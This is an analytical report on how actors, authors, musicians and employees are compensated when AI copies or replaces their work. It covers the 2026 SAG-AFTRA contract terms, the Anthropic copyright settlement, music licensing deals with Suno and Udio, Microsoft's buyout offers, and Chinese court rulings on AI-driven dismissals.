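The current film and television agreement runs from July 1, 2026, to June 30, 2030. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) sets out its AI terms, which close several gaps left in 2023.

A producer who licenses a replica an actor already owns must now pay at least the minimum daily rate for a performer. The actor also earns residuals, the payments for reruns and other later uses, whenever a human in the same part would have. For films and shows that start shooting on or after July 1, 2027, producers need an actor's consent to use a replica to dub a performance into another language.

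The agreement also bars producers from using replicas during a strike wherever they need the actor's consent and the actor could refuse to work. This matters beyond the copied actor's pay because strikes work by stopping production, and a studio with replicas and signed consents could otherwise have continued without the striking actors.

Producers can now make replicas from ordinary film footage, and the agreement gives these the same protections as replicas made from scans. A producer who sells a replica remains responsible for how the buyer uses it, unless the union approves the buyer and the buyer accepts the same obligations.

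Members ratified the agreement in June with 91.42 percent of the vote, but only 19.25 percent of eligible members returned ballots, according to Media City Groove, so about 17.6 percent of eligible members voted yes. The vote is weak evidence of whether actors accept AI, because the same ballot covered raises of 3 percent a year, higher health contributions and a plan to merge two pension funds. Some members objected to the four-year term because AI is changing so fast. SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026) reports that the studios proposed the extra year, and that the union agreed only after the studios made it worthwhile.

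Netflix has had a separate agreement with SAG-AFTRA since 2019 and reached a tentative new one in November 2026 (Fuster, 2026, *SAG-AFTRA Reaches Tentative Deal With Netflix on Stand-Alone Contract*). Union members had ratified new four-year contracts for television animation a few weeks earlier.

### The "Tilly tax" and the test that replaced it

In early 2026 the union's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, wanted a fee that would make a synthetic performer cost as much as a real actor. People called it the "Tilly tax", after Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated actress. The producer would have paid a compensation fund what a union member would have earned in the role. "We've got to make sure the economic incentives drive work for humans," Crabtree-Ireland told a labor meeting in March (Swezey, 2026, *Actors union is bargaining for ‘Tilly tax’ on AI film characters*).

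The studios would not consider a fee for synthetic performers. Two studio sources told TheWrap that such performers were still hypothetical for the studios, which have long been reluctant to write contract terms for technology they are not yet using (*SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*). That reluctance had also contributed to the breakdown of negotiations in 2023. This is reasonable for a company that does not know what it will need, but it means that a union can bargain over a technology only after employers have started to rely on it, when they have more to lose from a fee.

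The union got a test for the use of synthetic performers instead of a fee. Producers agreed to a principle "strongly favoring human performances" and said they do not intend to use a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the production. A producer who wants to use one must notify the union and bargain on a fixed schedule. If the producer breaks these commitments, the union can go to arbitration, where damages can exceed what a human would have earned.

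The agreement does not define "significant additional value". Crabtree-Ireland said the reasons producers offer include scenes too dangerous or physically impossible for a human and characters who are artificial in the story.

Under the agreement, "digital replication" may count as human performance in the comparison with a synthetic performer, so the producer must show that the synthetic performer adds significant value beyond what a replica could do. If a producer says that a fall from a building is too dangerous for an actor, the union can ask why a replica of an actor could not do it. Crabtree-Ireland sees little difference between what the two technologies can do, which makes the test very hard to pass. For him, the important difference is that a replica is based on a union member, who can refuse and must be paid.

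The same rule treats a replica as an acceptable substitute for a human in the role. The agreement has no similar test for replicas. A studio that wants to cast a famous actor's replica in a part someone else could have played needs that actor's consent and must pay at least the minimum, but it doesn't have to show that the replica adds anything. The test protects actors as a group against performers with no human source, but it doesn't protect individual actors from competition with replicas of other actors.

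### Whether an actor can really refuse

Under the 2025 commercials contract, the cost of refusing a replica is unusually easy to see. If an advertiser first asks to make one on the day of the shoot and the actor refuses in good faith, the advertiser may end the engagement and pay only for that day. In the example above, the actor would receive $855 instead of $10,000.

The contract requires advertisers to use "commercially reasonable efforts" to ask for an actor's consent at least 48 hours ahead, and to mention the replica in the casting notice when they already know they will make one. Earlier notice gives actors more time to decide, but nothing in the replica terms keeps the job open for an actor who refuses at that stage.

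The 2026 film agreement requires producers to have an "articulable business reason" for asking to scan someone, but they do not have to volunteer it. An actor has to ask, and a newcomer may not want to.

Well-known actors are in a much better position than background actors to refuse a scan. A studio that needs a particular star cannot replace him with someone more willing, so he can refuse and keep the part. A background actor is easy to replace. In a commercial, a general extra earns a single payment of $467 for unlimited use, so refusing a scan on the day does not reduce that day's pay, but the casting company may not call again.

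Actors can refuse most freely after the work is finished. An actor whose film came out two years ago can refuse to let the studio put her replica in the sequel without losing anything she has already earned. The requirement to ask again for each new project therefore protects actors more than the notice before the first scan does. The advance consent in the commercials contract weakens this protection, because the advertiser can ask for consent to later uses while the actor still needs the first job.

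Because refusing is often expensive, the minimum price provides much of the protection that consent is supposed to provide. An actor who cannot afford to say no can still count on 1.5 session fees and full use fees, and a more desperate actor cannot undercut her by accepting less. This is the usual advantage of bargaining as a group, but it does not help an actor who objects to being copied at all.

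### Who loses the work that a replica does

Suppose the yogurt company makes its second commercial with the first actor's replica instead of hiring another actor. At the rates in the table, the first actor receives $10,428 without working another day. The benefit contributions rise by $100. The second actor loses $10,000 and has no claim to compensation.

If the company used a synthetic performer beside a human actor instead, the benefit plans would receive $11,584, or $9,234 more than if it had hired her, so members would share almost everything she lost. The fee on synthetic performers therefore spreads the gains from substitution far more widely than the fee on replicas, which goes mostly to the person copied. The film agreement makes synthetic performers much harder to use than replicas, which pushes producers toward the technology whose payments go to fewer people.

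Even the shared money may not reach the actors who need it. Members qualify for the union's health plan by earning enough under its contracts, and the 2026 agreement raises that threshold by 1 percent a year. An actor who keeps losing parts to synthetic performers could fall below it and lose her coverage, even though the fees for those performers help fund the plan.

A replica does not always take work from another actor. The yogurt company might have brought back the same actor to play the same character, in which case the replica replaces only that actor's own day on set, and the actor is better off by $428 and a free day. A replica that finishes a scene for an actor who has fallen ill takes no work from anyone. A replica takes work from other actors when it lets a popular performer accept a part in a commercial or film that she would otherwise be too busy to play. Until now, other actors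 have played those parts.

The contracts offer some protection to extras, the least powerful performers. An advertiser cannot use a replica of an extra to avoid hiring that person, and it must employ 45 registered extras, not counting replicas, before filling out a crowd with people from outside the register. Unlike the payment for a principal actor's replica, these rules preserve some jobs.

What actors earn from voice replicas depends heavily on the contract. The union's minimum for an off-camera voice is $643 a session and $7,500 for a year of streaming, and a voice replica in a commercial earns its owner $7,822 for the year. On a voice marketplace, customers typically pay by the amount of speech they generate with an actor's cloned voice. For a 30-second script of about 75 words, a marketplace would have to pay the actor more than $100 a word to match the union rate. Marketplaces instead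 offer actors many small sales, which favors voices that suit many customers.

Union rules also make it difficult for members to use open marketplaces. SAG-AFTRA bars members from letting a replica perform in any type of work its contracts cover unless the production is under a union contract. A member therefore cannot offer her voice to every customer who wants to make a commercial with it. Nonunion actors can, and they compete with members for the same advertisers.

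### Fees, uncertainty and the argument for a ban

Crabtree-Ireland responds to members who fear for their jobs by arguing that the film agreement makes synthetic performers risky to use. He expects bargaining and arbitration over one to take about a month, which a producer would have to fit around shooting schedules, soundstages and the availability of directors and actors. The producer could then lose and owe damages of unknown size, an uncertainty he told TheWrap "is itself a deterrent."

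In the short run he may well be right, and the test could deter more than the Tilly tax would have. A studio can budget for a fee equal to an actor's pay, and may still save on travel and shooting days. Open-ended damages are harder to plan around. But the uncertainty will shrink as arbitrators decide cases. If an arbitrator accepted a weak reason as "significant additional value", every other studio would learn how to qualify, and the union could not renegotiate the wording until 2030. A fee would have kept costing producers money for as long as they used the technology, provided the union could keep it in the contract.

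Nobody can yet judge the deterrent by its results, because the studios described synthetic performers as hypothetical before the agreement took effect. The commercials contract will produce better evidence, because it requires the benefit plans to tell the union, for each synthetic performer that appears with a human, which commercial it was in, what role it played and how much the advertiser paid.

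The objection to both the fee and the test is that they allow synthetic performers in principle. Once a contract sets a price for a synthetic performer, or a reason that justifies using one, the only question left is how many there will be. An actor who thinks performing should be reserved for humans would want the union to forbid synthetic performers outright. She could also argue that each contract makes the next concession easier, since studios that have used replicas for four years will not readily give them up.

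According to TheWrap, no union could negotiate an outright ban. The East Coast longshoremen did win a ban on fully automated terminals, but they had more leverage than actors because cargo bound for New York has to come ashore nearby, while an advertiser can make a commercial anywhere without union actors. Television producers similarly avoided the musicians' charge in the 1950s by buying music recorded abroad.

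The fee and the test bind only companies that sign the union's contracts, and a ban would too. How much the union can demand through any of them depends on what a company would lose by doing without union actors. A studio that sells films on its stars' names would lose a great deal. An advertiser that wants an anonymous face for a yogurt commercial might lose very little, and the 2025 contract left the fee for commercials with no human actors to be negotiated.

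## Payments to authors and musicians for AI training

Actors can bargain over a replica of themselves before a studio makes one, but most authors and musicians learned of AI companies copying their work only after it happened. Training a generative model means adjusting it on a huge number of examples until it can produce new text, pictures or music of the same kind. The model can then produce an article or background track that a company would otherwise have paid someone to make.

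Creators get money for AI training through settlements and licenses. In a settlement, a company that copied work without permission pays to end a lawsuit. This resembles Calabresi and Melamed's liability rule, because the company takes first and a court approves the price afterwards. In a license, the company pays for permission before it trains, which resembles their property rule because the owner can refuse. But the owner is often a publisher or record company, not the person who wrote or played the work.

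### The Anthropic settlement

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, downloaded books from two pirate libraries in 2021 and 2022, and three authors sued. The Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* explains that in June 2025 Judge William Alsup found that training on legally acquired books was fair use, which copyright law allows without permission. He found that downloading pirated copies was not fair use, and he let the authors sue on behalf of other copyright owners only over the piracy. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, and the settlement won final approval on July 20, 2026.

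The money therefore compensates copyright owners for piracy, not for training or for work lost to Claude. Anthropic told the court that it had not used the pirated files to train any model it released commercially. Under Alsup's reasoning, a company that buys one copy of each book owes the author nothing more, but his ruling on training binds only the three authors who sued.

The settlement covers 482,460 books. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) estimates the payment at about $3,000 a book, four times the usual legal minimum of $750. The legal maximum was $150,000, and some authors objected that the payment was too low. The judge answered that they could have lost at trial, and that even a verdict of many billions might not have survived later proceedings.

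The judge also cut the lawyers' fees from the requested $187.5 million to about $101.56 million, which left more for the owners. The owners claimed 440,490 books. The first installment, due in the week of November 23, was $2,203.56 a book, or about 70 percent of the total, which implies a total of about $3,150 a book. Anthropic owes the rest within 30 days of its stock market listing in November.

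For most books, the author and publisher each get half by default, so a sole author receives about $1,575. Authors who published their own books or got their rights back can claim the full amount. Textbooks have no default split, and many educational publishers want to apply the royalty rate in the author's contract, according to the Authors Guild's *Important Information Regarding Anthropic Copyright Settlement Claim Notices* (2026). With a 10 percent royalty, the author would get about $315 and the publisher $2,835. At the default split, a publisher with 1,000 books on the list would receive about $1.6 million.

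A book qualified for payment only if it had an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent and someone had registered its copyright in time, which was often the publisher's job. Macmillan has offered to make up the money its authors lost because it failed to register their books. Authors whose books are not on the list of qualifying works can still sue.

Owners of 1,802 books, less than half a percent of the total, opted out of the settlement in time. This is weak evidence that authors accept AI. Those who took the money gave up only claims over past copying, and kept the right to sue over what the models produce and over anything Anthropic does later. Those who refused would have had to bring their own cases. Several objectors wanted licensing schemes, credit for sources or the deletion of models, but the judge ruled that these went beyond what the settlement could provide.

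Anthropic's settlement with authors is a fixed sum, like the West Coast longshoremen's fund. Anthropic owes authors nothing extra each time a customer uses Claude instead of hiring a writer, so the payment gives nobody a reason to replace writers more slowly.

### Licenses for books, news and music

In an early book license, HarperCollins asked some authors in November 2024 to let an AI company train on their older nonfiction titles for three years. The license paid $5,000 a title, half of it to the author, and the publisher left out any book whose author declined. The author's $2,500 was more than most authors will get from Anthropic, and it was payment for permission, while Anthropic's payments are for a past wrong.

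Journalists on a newspaper's staff usually have no such choice, because their employer owns what they write. In 2025 Amazon agreed to pay The New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year to use its articles, according to The Wall Street Journal. Copyright law gives a staff reporter no right to withhold an article from that deal and no share of the fee, so any share has to come from a contract with the newspaper.

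In music, the licenses resulted from lawsuits. Suno and Udio run services that turn a written request into a song, and in 2024 the three largest record companies sued them. Complete Music Update's *Universal has settled its lawsuit with Udio and signed AI deals* attributes the settlements that followed partly to the risk of billions of dollars in damages. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025 for a payment and new licenses covering recordings and songwriting, and Warner settled with both Suno and Udio.

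Suno agreed to replace its models as part of its deal with Warner. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music* (2026) reports that Suno released the new models on September 9, 2026. Suno trained them on music licensed from Warner, BMG and the distributor Believe, along with data on which songs its users preferred. Universal and Sony were still suing Suno, and the new models contain none of their recordings.

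Warner's chief executive, Robert Kyncl, told staff that artists and songwriters would share in the revenue from Suno's more than 2 million paying subscribers, according to Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters* (2026). He gave no percentage. ArtistDirect's *Suno Launches v6 AI Music Models with Licensed Catalogs* (2026) reports that the record companies decide how to distribute the money and that nobody has disclosed the financial terms or which artists consented.

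Artists can refuse different uses of their music at different AI companies. Udio promises in its published answers to customers that artists must opt in before its new service uses their music, according to Mixmag's *Warner Music strikes licensing deal with AI start-up Udio following infringement settlement*. At Suno, the companies choose the recordings, and ArtistDirect's *Suno Launches v6 AI Music Models with Warner, BMG, and Believe Partnerships* (2026) says artists have the option to join future products. An artist who declines a later product, such as a tool for remixing her songs, may therefore find that her music has already helped train the model behind it. The day after Universal's deal with Udio, the Music Artists Coalition, a nonprofit that represents music creators, asked for clarity on consent and on how the company would split the revenue, according to Music Business Worldwide's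 *UMG’s Udio deal prompts questions from Irving Azoff*.

### Dividing a pool among millions of works

The simplest way to divide a lump sum or revenue share from an AI company is by share of the catalogue, so a record company that supplies a tenth of the recordings gets a tenth of the money. The Anthropic settlement does this for books, counting every title equally. This method costs little to run, but an obscure album earns as much as a famous one.

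Paying by use rewards the works that people ask for. It is easy to apply if a customer chooses a singer's licensed voice or remixes a particular song. It is much harder if the customer asks for "a sad piano piece", because the model has drawn on many recordings and none of them appears in the result.

A hypothetical example shows how little either method pays most creators. Suppose 2 million subscribers each pay $10 a month, or $240 million a year in total, and 30 percent of that, $72 million, goes to the owners of 10 million recordings. Suppose also that the artist's contract gives her a quarter of what the owner receives, and that under payment by use the most popular 1 percent of recordings earn 80 percent of the money.

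| | Owner receives per year | Artist receives per year |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares, any recording | $7.20 | $1.80 |
| By use, a recording in the top 1% | $576 | $144 |
| By use, any other recording | $1.45 | $0.36 |

An artist with 200 recordings would earn $360 a year from equal shares, or $73 if the company paid by use and none of the recordings was popular. A record company with a million recordings would collect $7.2 million from equal shares and keep $5.4 million after paying its artists. Doubling the royalty pool would double these figures, but most artists would still get less than a day's pay per recording. The Anthropic payments look large by comparison because the piracy claims were strong and the list of books was short. The same $1.5 billion spread over 10 million books would have been $150 each.

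Some researchers want to pay for each work according to how much it contributed to a particular output. *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) proposes using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing what a group has earned together. Each member receives the average amount by which adding them raises the total, calculated over every possible order of adding the members one at a time.

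Suppose a model trained on two recordings makes a song worth $80. If it had been trained on recording A alone, it could have made a version worth $60. With B alone, the version would have been worth $40, and with neither, nothing. A adds $60 if it comes first and $40 if it comes second, so it earns the average, $50. B adds $40 or $20, so it earns $30. The two payments add up to the full $80. Paying each recording only what the song would lose without it would give A $40 and B $20, a total of $60.

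For an actual model, the researchers would measure the value of a set of works by how likely a model trained only on those works would be to produce the output. Exact calculation becomes impossible as the number of works grows, because even 20 works form more than a million sets, and each set needs its own model. A practical scheme would have to group works by owner and estimate the rest, and creators would have to trust the estimates.

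Even a perfect calculation would favor unusual works. If any one of 1,000 similar recordings were enough to make the $80 song, each would earn 8 cents. A musician who plays competently in a common style would get almost nothing, though she may be the easiest to replace. All of these methods base payment on how much a work contributed to the model, but a creator's loss depends on how much paid work she loses to it.

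### What creators have lost

The clearest early evidence on lost income comes from online freelance marketplaces. In *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) compared freelancers in occupations that ChatGPT affected strongly with those in other occupations, before and after its release in November 2022. Relative to the others, the strongly affected freelancers got about 2 percent fewer jobs a month and earned about 5 percent less after the release. A good record did not protect freelancers, and the most successful may have lost more than others.

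Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025), in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, found a larger drop in demand. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, advertisements for writing and coding work fell 21 percent relative to those for work that depends on manual skills. After image generators came out, advertisements for image work fell 17 percent. The jobs that remained were more complex and paid better, so income probably fell by less than the number of advertisements.

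For a freelance writer who earned $40,000 a year, a 5 percent loss is $2,000 a year. An author's half of the one-time Anthropic payment for one book, about $1,575, would cover a little over nine months of that loss. This comparison overstates how well the settlement compensates freelancers, because many people who write product descriptions or marketing copy have never published a book. Both studies measured the effects of early tools. Current models are far more capable, so the losses may have grown, though marketplace data don't include any work that freelancers found elsewhere.

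In early 2024 the Society of Authors, a British trade union, surveyed its members about AI. Among those who replied, 26 percent of illustrators and 36 percent of translators said they had already lost work to it, and 37 percent of illustrators and 43 percent of translators said their income had fallen in value. Members who had been hurt had more reason to reply, so these shares are probably too high for the two professions as a whole.

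The streaming service Deezer receives about 90,000 fully AI-generated songs a day, roughly half of all new uploads, according to Stenlund (2026), in *Skivbranschen tvingas närma sig AI-musik*. These figures don't measure how much income musicians lose. A song that nobody plays takes almost nothing from other musicians, because streaming services mostly pay by share of listening. Streaming figures also leave out musicians who lose work on advertisements and film scores, where one AI track can replace a whole recording session.

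### Session players and newcomers

Musicians who play on other people's records seldom own rights in them. Their union, the American Federation of Musicians, sued companies in the Universal and Warner groups in June 2026 over the Suno and Udio licenses. Its contract requires a record company to notify the union and pay the players when it licenses their recordings for a purpose the contract does not cover. In its amended complaint, the union argues that AI training is a "new use" under this provision and that the companies licensed thousands of covered recordings without notice or payment, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US musicians’ union files amended lawsuit against Universal and Warner*.

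The companies reply that the provision sets no rate for AI, so the union should settle the matter in contract talks. *AFM Union Battles UMG and Warner Over AI Licensing Payouts* (Houghton, 2026) reports the union's answer that the record companies complained of harm to human creators when they sued Suno and Udio in 2024, then argued that the same people were owed nothing once they had licenses to sell. In mid-September the judge was still considering whether to dismiss the case. The union was due to resume talks with the record companies on November 3. Its campaign, *Human Made Human Paid*, asks for consent, credit and pay whenever AI companies use musicians' work.

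The union's charge of hypocrisy is fair, but it doesn't settle what the contract means. The missing rate is a stronger point for the companies. But a clause about new uses could hardly list rates for uses nobody had thought of, and if the missing rate were a complete defense, the clause would protect musicians only against uses that were already familiar.

Winning would help the players on the licensed recordings, but not a violinist who graduates next year and finds that advertisers now generate their string parts with AI. She has no recordings to license and no contract to enforce. The royalty of the 1940s could at least have paid her to play a free concert.

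Young writers and illustrators have the same problem. Licenses pay for work that already exists, and people usually build a body of work by taking the small commissions that AI can now complete. A fund that pays based on past work therefore gives money to people who had careers before the model was released.

### Sharing the gains or paying for replacement

Kyncl calls licensing the "most effective lever" Warner has for protecting its artists and songwriters. On this view, AI companies will build music models anyway, and a license at least gives creators a continuing share of the revenue. As concessions, Suno also retired its unlicensed models, promised to mark its songs so that others can detect them, and limited how many songs subscribers can download each month.

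This argument's weakness is that the gains go first to the owners of large catalogues. Record companies decide how much of Suno's money reaches artists, and session players have had to sue for any of it. This is a reason to demand better licenses rather than refuse them. The actors' union has a minimum price for a digital replica that no member can undercut, and musicians could similarly seek a minimum share of license revenue.

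A harder objection is that licenses pay for the replacement of musicians and make it legal. Suno's old models faced lawsuits, and a Munich court ruled against the company in July 2026. Warner, a major record company, supports Suno's licensed models and now earns more as people make more AI music. It therefore has less reason to resist a product that could replace musicians who play on its records.

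The reply is that one singer's refusal would not have stopped Suno, since it released its new models without any recordings from Universal or Sony. If other courts follow Alsup's view of fair use, creators who hold out for a ban may get neither the ban nor the money. This argument is convincing for a single artist, who loses income by refusing and changes nothing, but less convincing for the record companies, which won concessions from Suno and Udio by suing together and could have asked for stricter limits on what the models produce.

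Licenses also do little to slow replacement. In the invented example, the owners' 30 percent adds $3 to a $10 monthly subscription. Even three times that fee would not matter to an advertiser deciding whether to pay a pianist several hundred dollars for a session. The charge on each commercial track would have to come close to the pianist's pay to change that decision, just as the charge for some synthetic performers in advertisements comes close to a human performer's pay. A record company has little reason to ask for so much, because fewer customers would then make AI music and its license revenue would fall.

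## Employees paid to leave or to train their replacement

Most employees own no copyright in their work, have no famous face or voice to license, and belong to no union that could negotiate compensation for replacing them. In the United States, an employer can usually dismiss them without severance. When a company reorganizes around AI, the company mostly decides what they receive. In 2026, several large technology companies offered employees money to leave.

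### Microsoft's two offers

Microsoft made the best-documented offers. In April 2026 it invited about 8,750 employees, or 7 percent of its US workforce, to retire early. An employee's age and years of service had to add up to at least 70, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft employees learn details of voluntary retirement package* (2026). On October 26 the company made a wider offer to about 60,000 people in the United States, Britain, Canada and India, 27 percent of its workforce. They have until December 9 to decide, and those who accept will leave on December 31.

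The table compares the US terms of Microsoft's spring and autumn offers. The spring terms come from AllMind's *Microsoft's first-ever voluntary retirement offer for 8,500-plus US employees*, and the autumn terms from Ingham (2026), *Microsoft staff have until 9 December to decide on exit offer*.

| | Retirement offer, April | Exit offer, October |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | Up to 39 weeks' base pay | 8 to 39 weeks' base pay |
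| Company stock | Up to a year of further vesting | A year of further vesting |
| Health coverage | Five years | Continues for a time |
| Rehiring | Not reported | Barred for two years |
| Take-up | More than 30 percent | Microsoft expects under 5 percent |

The October payment is two weeks' pay for every six months of service, so an employee reaches the maximum after just under ten years. Someone with ten years at Microsoft and a salary of $150,000 would receive that maximum of nine months' pay, or $112,500. The factory workers in the wage insurance study lost almost two and a half years' pay in the four years after their layoffs. Software workers may well find new jobs faster, but nine months' pay would not cover a loss that large.

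Millward (2026), in *Microsoft Confirms About 60,000 Employees Eligible For Voluntary Exit Offer*, calculated that 18,000 people would leave if take-up matched the spring rate. Take-up is unlikely to be that high, because the spring offer went to long-serving employees, many of them close to retirement, and five years of health coverage is worth a lot to an American too young for Medicare, the public insurance that starts at 65.

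Microsoft expected the spring offer to cost $900 million and later reported spending less. Even the full amount would have been under $345,000 for each person who left, and less than 1 percent of the $115.9 billion the company spent on property and equipment that year.

### Whether AI was the reason

Microsoft has not claimed that AI will do the work of the people who leave. On July 6 it cut about 4,800 jobs. Its chief people officer, Coleman, told staff in *The latest in our company transformation* that AI was not replacing those roles, although it could now do some everyday tasks. Millward notes that Coleman's October memo did not mention AI.

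The financial link is much better supported. Microsoft's spending on property and equipment rose by almost 80 percent in a year as it built data centers, and analysts at the bank KeyBanc attributed the October offer to Microsoft's efforts to protect profit margins. A company that cuts its payroll to pay for data centers has eliminated jobs because of AI, even if AI has not taken over the work. Google also offered buyouts to some employees in June, and extended them in November to staff in Canada, France, Germany, Japan and Switzerland, while its parent company looked for savings to offset heavy AI spending, according to *Google expands voluntary buyouts to 5 countries* (Mion, 2026).

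New York requires companies with 50 or more full-time workers to give 90 days' notice of a large layoff. Since March 2025, the notice form has included a checkbox for whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed, and an employer that ticks it must name the technology. The National Law Review reports that more than 160 companies filed notices in a little over a year, and none blamed AI or automation.

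Employers blame AI for job cuts much more freely in public. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) cites a count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. In the first eleven months of 2026, employers gave AI as a reason for 142,393 announced job cuts, 21 percent of all announced cuts, up from 54,694 in the same months of 2025.

Neither figure is a good measure of displacement. A company that tells the press it is replacing staff with AI may impress investors, but telling a labor department the same thing could bring obligations. SHRM, an association of human resources managers, described New York's proposal in January 2025 as requiring employers that blamed AI to give the laid-off workers access to training. Zero is therefore hard to believe, and the larger number probably includes some cuts that had other causes. Buyouts make the count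 even less reliable, because layoff-notice laws generally don't cover people who leave voluntarily. A fund that paid only when an employer admitted to replacing workers with AI would have paid nobody in New York during that first year.

California's governor signed a law on September 30, 2026, that requires employers to disclose when AI or other automation causes a mass layoff, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*. New York's legislature has passed a bill that would require businesses with more than 50 employees to report annually on how AI affects their hiring, according to the Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). In August its sponsors were still urging the governor to sign it. Unlike layoff notices, these annual reports could reveal jobs that companies have stopped filling.

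### What it costs to refuse

Whether a buyout is really voluntary depends on what happens to people who refuse it. Suppose losing her job would cost an employee $100,000, as it would have cost workers A and B, and the company will pay $40,000 in severance to anyone it lays off later. If she refuses the buyout and is then laid off, she will be $60,000 worse off. If the probability of that layoff is *p*, refusing costs her *p* × $60,000 on average, so the smallest buyout she would accept, if she cares only about the average, is $100,000 − *p* × $60,000.

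| Chance of a later layoff | Smallest buyout she would accept | Her loss if she accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $100,000 | $0 |
| 25% | $85,000 | $15,000 |
| 50% | $70,000 | $30,000 |
| 90% | $46,000 | $54,000 |

Her loss from leaving the job is the same in every row. The company can get her to agree for less because she is more afraid of what will happen if she stays, and a cautious person would accept even less than the table shows. Her signature proves only that she preferred the money to the risk, not that the money made up for losing the job.

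Microsoft's employees had reason to expect layoffs. Around the time of the spring offer, finance chief Amy Hood said the company's headcount would keep falling in the next financial year. On the day of the July cuts, Coleman warned that other parts of the business would need to make similar changes.

But the size of the October payment weakens that threat. A spokesperson told Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft offers buyouts to nearly 30% of workforce in ongoing AI shift*, that the terms would be consistent with Microsoft's standard separation packages. If the buyout in the example were also $40,000, the employee would certainly lose $60,000 by accepting and would only risk losing the same amount by refusing, so she should stay. An offer like that appeals mainly to people who already wanted to leave, which fits the 3 to 5 percent take-up that Microsoft says other large technology companies have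 seen. Employees still have a reason to sign if they suspect that later severance will be smaller, or that the company will dismiss them for poor performance and pay nothing.

Time to think helps employees a little. Those who accept the October offer have seven days to change their minds. Federal law already requires a similar period when workers aged 40 or over sign away age discrimination claims. A bill pending in New York would set mandatory periods for considering and revoking severance agreements that waive legal claims, according to WilmerHale's *New York Employment Law Developments to Watch* (2026). Such rules protect people from signing in a panic, but an employee who expects a spring layoff will still expect it after three weeks.

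### The employers' case for buyouts

Employers can answer that dismissal would be worse. An employment lawyer named Moran told Fortune (2026) that a buyout lets a company cut staff while sparing good and loyal workers a layoff. It also lowers the risk of lawsuits, since the company does not have to judge each person's skills and performance to decide who goes.

The best argument for buyouts is that employees know their own circumstances. If a company needs to cut one of two jobs, and one employee plans to retire next year while the other has just bought a house, a $40,000 offer will probably attract the one about to retire, whereas a manager choosing whom to lay off might pick the new homeowner. Voluntary departures seem to have spared some people at Microsoft from layoffs. *Microsoft's workforce reduction strategy* (Barth, 2026) summarizes Business Insider reporting that the company's July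 layoffs were smaller than those of the previous July partly because of its retirement program.

This is a good reason to prefer buyouts to layoffs when a company is going to shrink anyway. It does not show that the company needed to shrink, and it leaves out the people the company would otherwise have hired. Microsoft employed 5,000 fewer people in June 2026 than a year earlier, and someone who might have applied for one of those jobs has no buyout offer to accept or refuse.

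### Teaching an AI system to do the job

Companies often need records of people doing a job to build an AI system that can take it over, such as customer calls, corrected documents or the steps an accountant takes to close the books. The employees who produce those records seldom have any rights in them. In the United States, the employer owns the copyright in what employees write as part of their job, and copyright does not protect skills or methods. Independent contractors initially own the copyright in what they write, but a company can require them to sign it over as a condition of the work. Unless their contract provides for more, both employees and contractors stop being paid when the work ends, however long the company keeps using the system.

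The law is no more settled in China, where a company in Shandong Province drew wide attention in 2026 after media reported that it was using an AI replica of a former employee to carry on his tasks (eHangzhou, *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case*, 2026). An actor with a union contract could have demanded a fee and required the company to ask for consent again each time. Wang Tianyu, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, said that such experiments raise basic questions for labor law, including how far a worker's rights over his own personality extend.

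Even a legal right to refuse would give most employees little bargaining power. Suppose a firm with 100 customer service agents offers $2,000 to anyone who lets it record a month of calls, and 20 agree. If those recordings are enough to train a system that replaces 50 agents who earn $40,000 each, the firm pays $40,000 once and saves $2 million a year in wages, less the cost of running the system. The 80 agents who refused are no safer than the 20 who agreed. Unlike a studio that wants a particular star, this firm could train its system on almost anyone's calls. The agents could protect themselves only by refusing together, as the East Coast longshoremen did.

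### Dismissal because of AI in China

A technology company in Hangzhou, China, paid a supervisor surnamed Zhou 25,000 yuan a month, about $3,640, to check a language model's answers. In 2025 it decided that AI could do the checking and offered him a lower position at 15,000 yuan. When he refused, the company dismissed him. An arbitration panel and two courts found the dismissal unlawful.

China's Labor Contract Law lets an employer end a contract when a major change in "objective circumstances", such as a merger or relocation, makes the contract impossible to perform. The Hangzhou court held that a cheaper way of doing the work was not such a change, and that a 40 percent pay cut was not a reasonable reassignment. According to Fortune, the court said in a separate statement that companies cannot unilaterally dismiss people or cut their pay because of technological progress.

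A Beijing arbitration panel had reached the same conclusion about a man who had collected map data by hand since 2009. His employer switched to automated collection in 2024 and abolished his department. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), the panel and two courts treated the switch as the company's own business decision. They reasoned that the company could have foreseen the risks of new technology and so could not shift them to the employee. For employees, this reasoning is more persuasive than Hicks's use of foresight to argue against compensation, because the company chooses the technology and when to adopt it.

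The Beijing employer had to pay compensation for unlawful dismissal, which is double the normal severance. Chinese severance is generally one month's pay for each year of service, so with the doubling, the man's fifteen and a half years would entitle him to about 31 months' pay. Zhou was awarded more than 260,000 yuan, including related losses, according to Sixth Tone's *AI Took His Job. A Chinese Court Awarded Him $38,000*. That is a little over ten months' salary. His employer had offered him 311,695 yuan when it dismissed him. eHangzhou describes the award as additional compensation, and if Zhou received both sums, he got almost 23 months' pay. If the award replaced the offer, he got less than he would have by accepting it.

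Zhou could refuse the demotion, but he still lost the job. In Calabresi and Melamed's terms, the rulings worked like a liability rule. Employers can also lawfully replace people with AI by ending a contract by mutual agreement, or by making redundancies after a major technological innovation if they follow the required procedure. Taylor Wessing advises them to try retraining, a transfer or new contract terms first. German law similarly allows an employer that automates a job to dismiss the worker only if it has no other position for that person, according to DW (2026).

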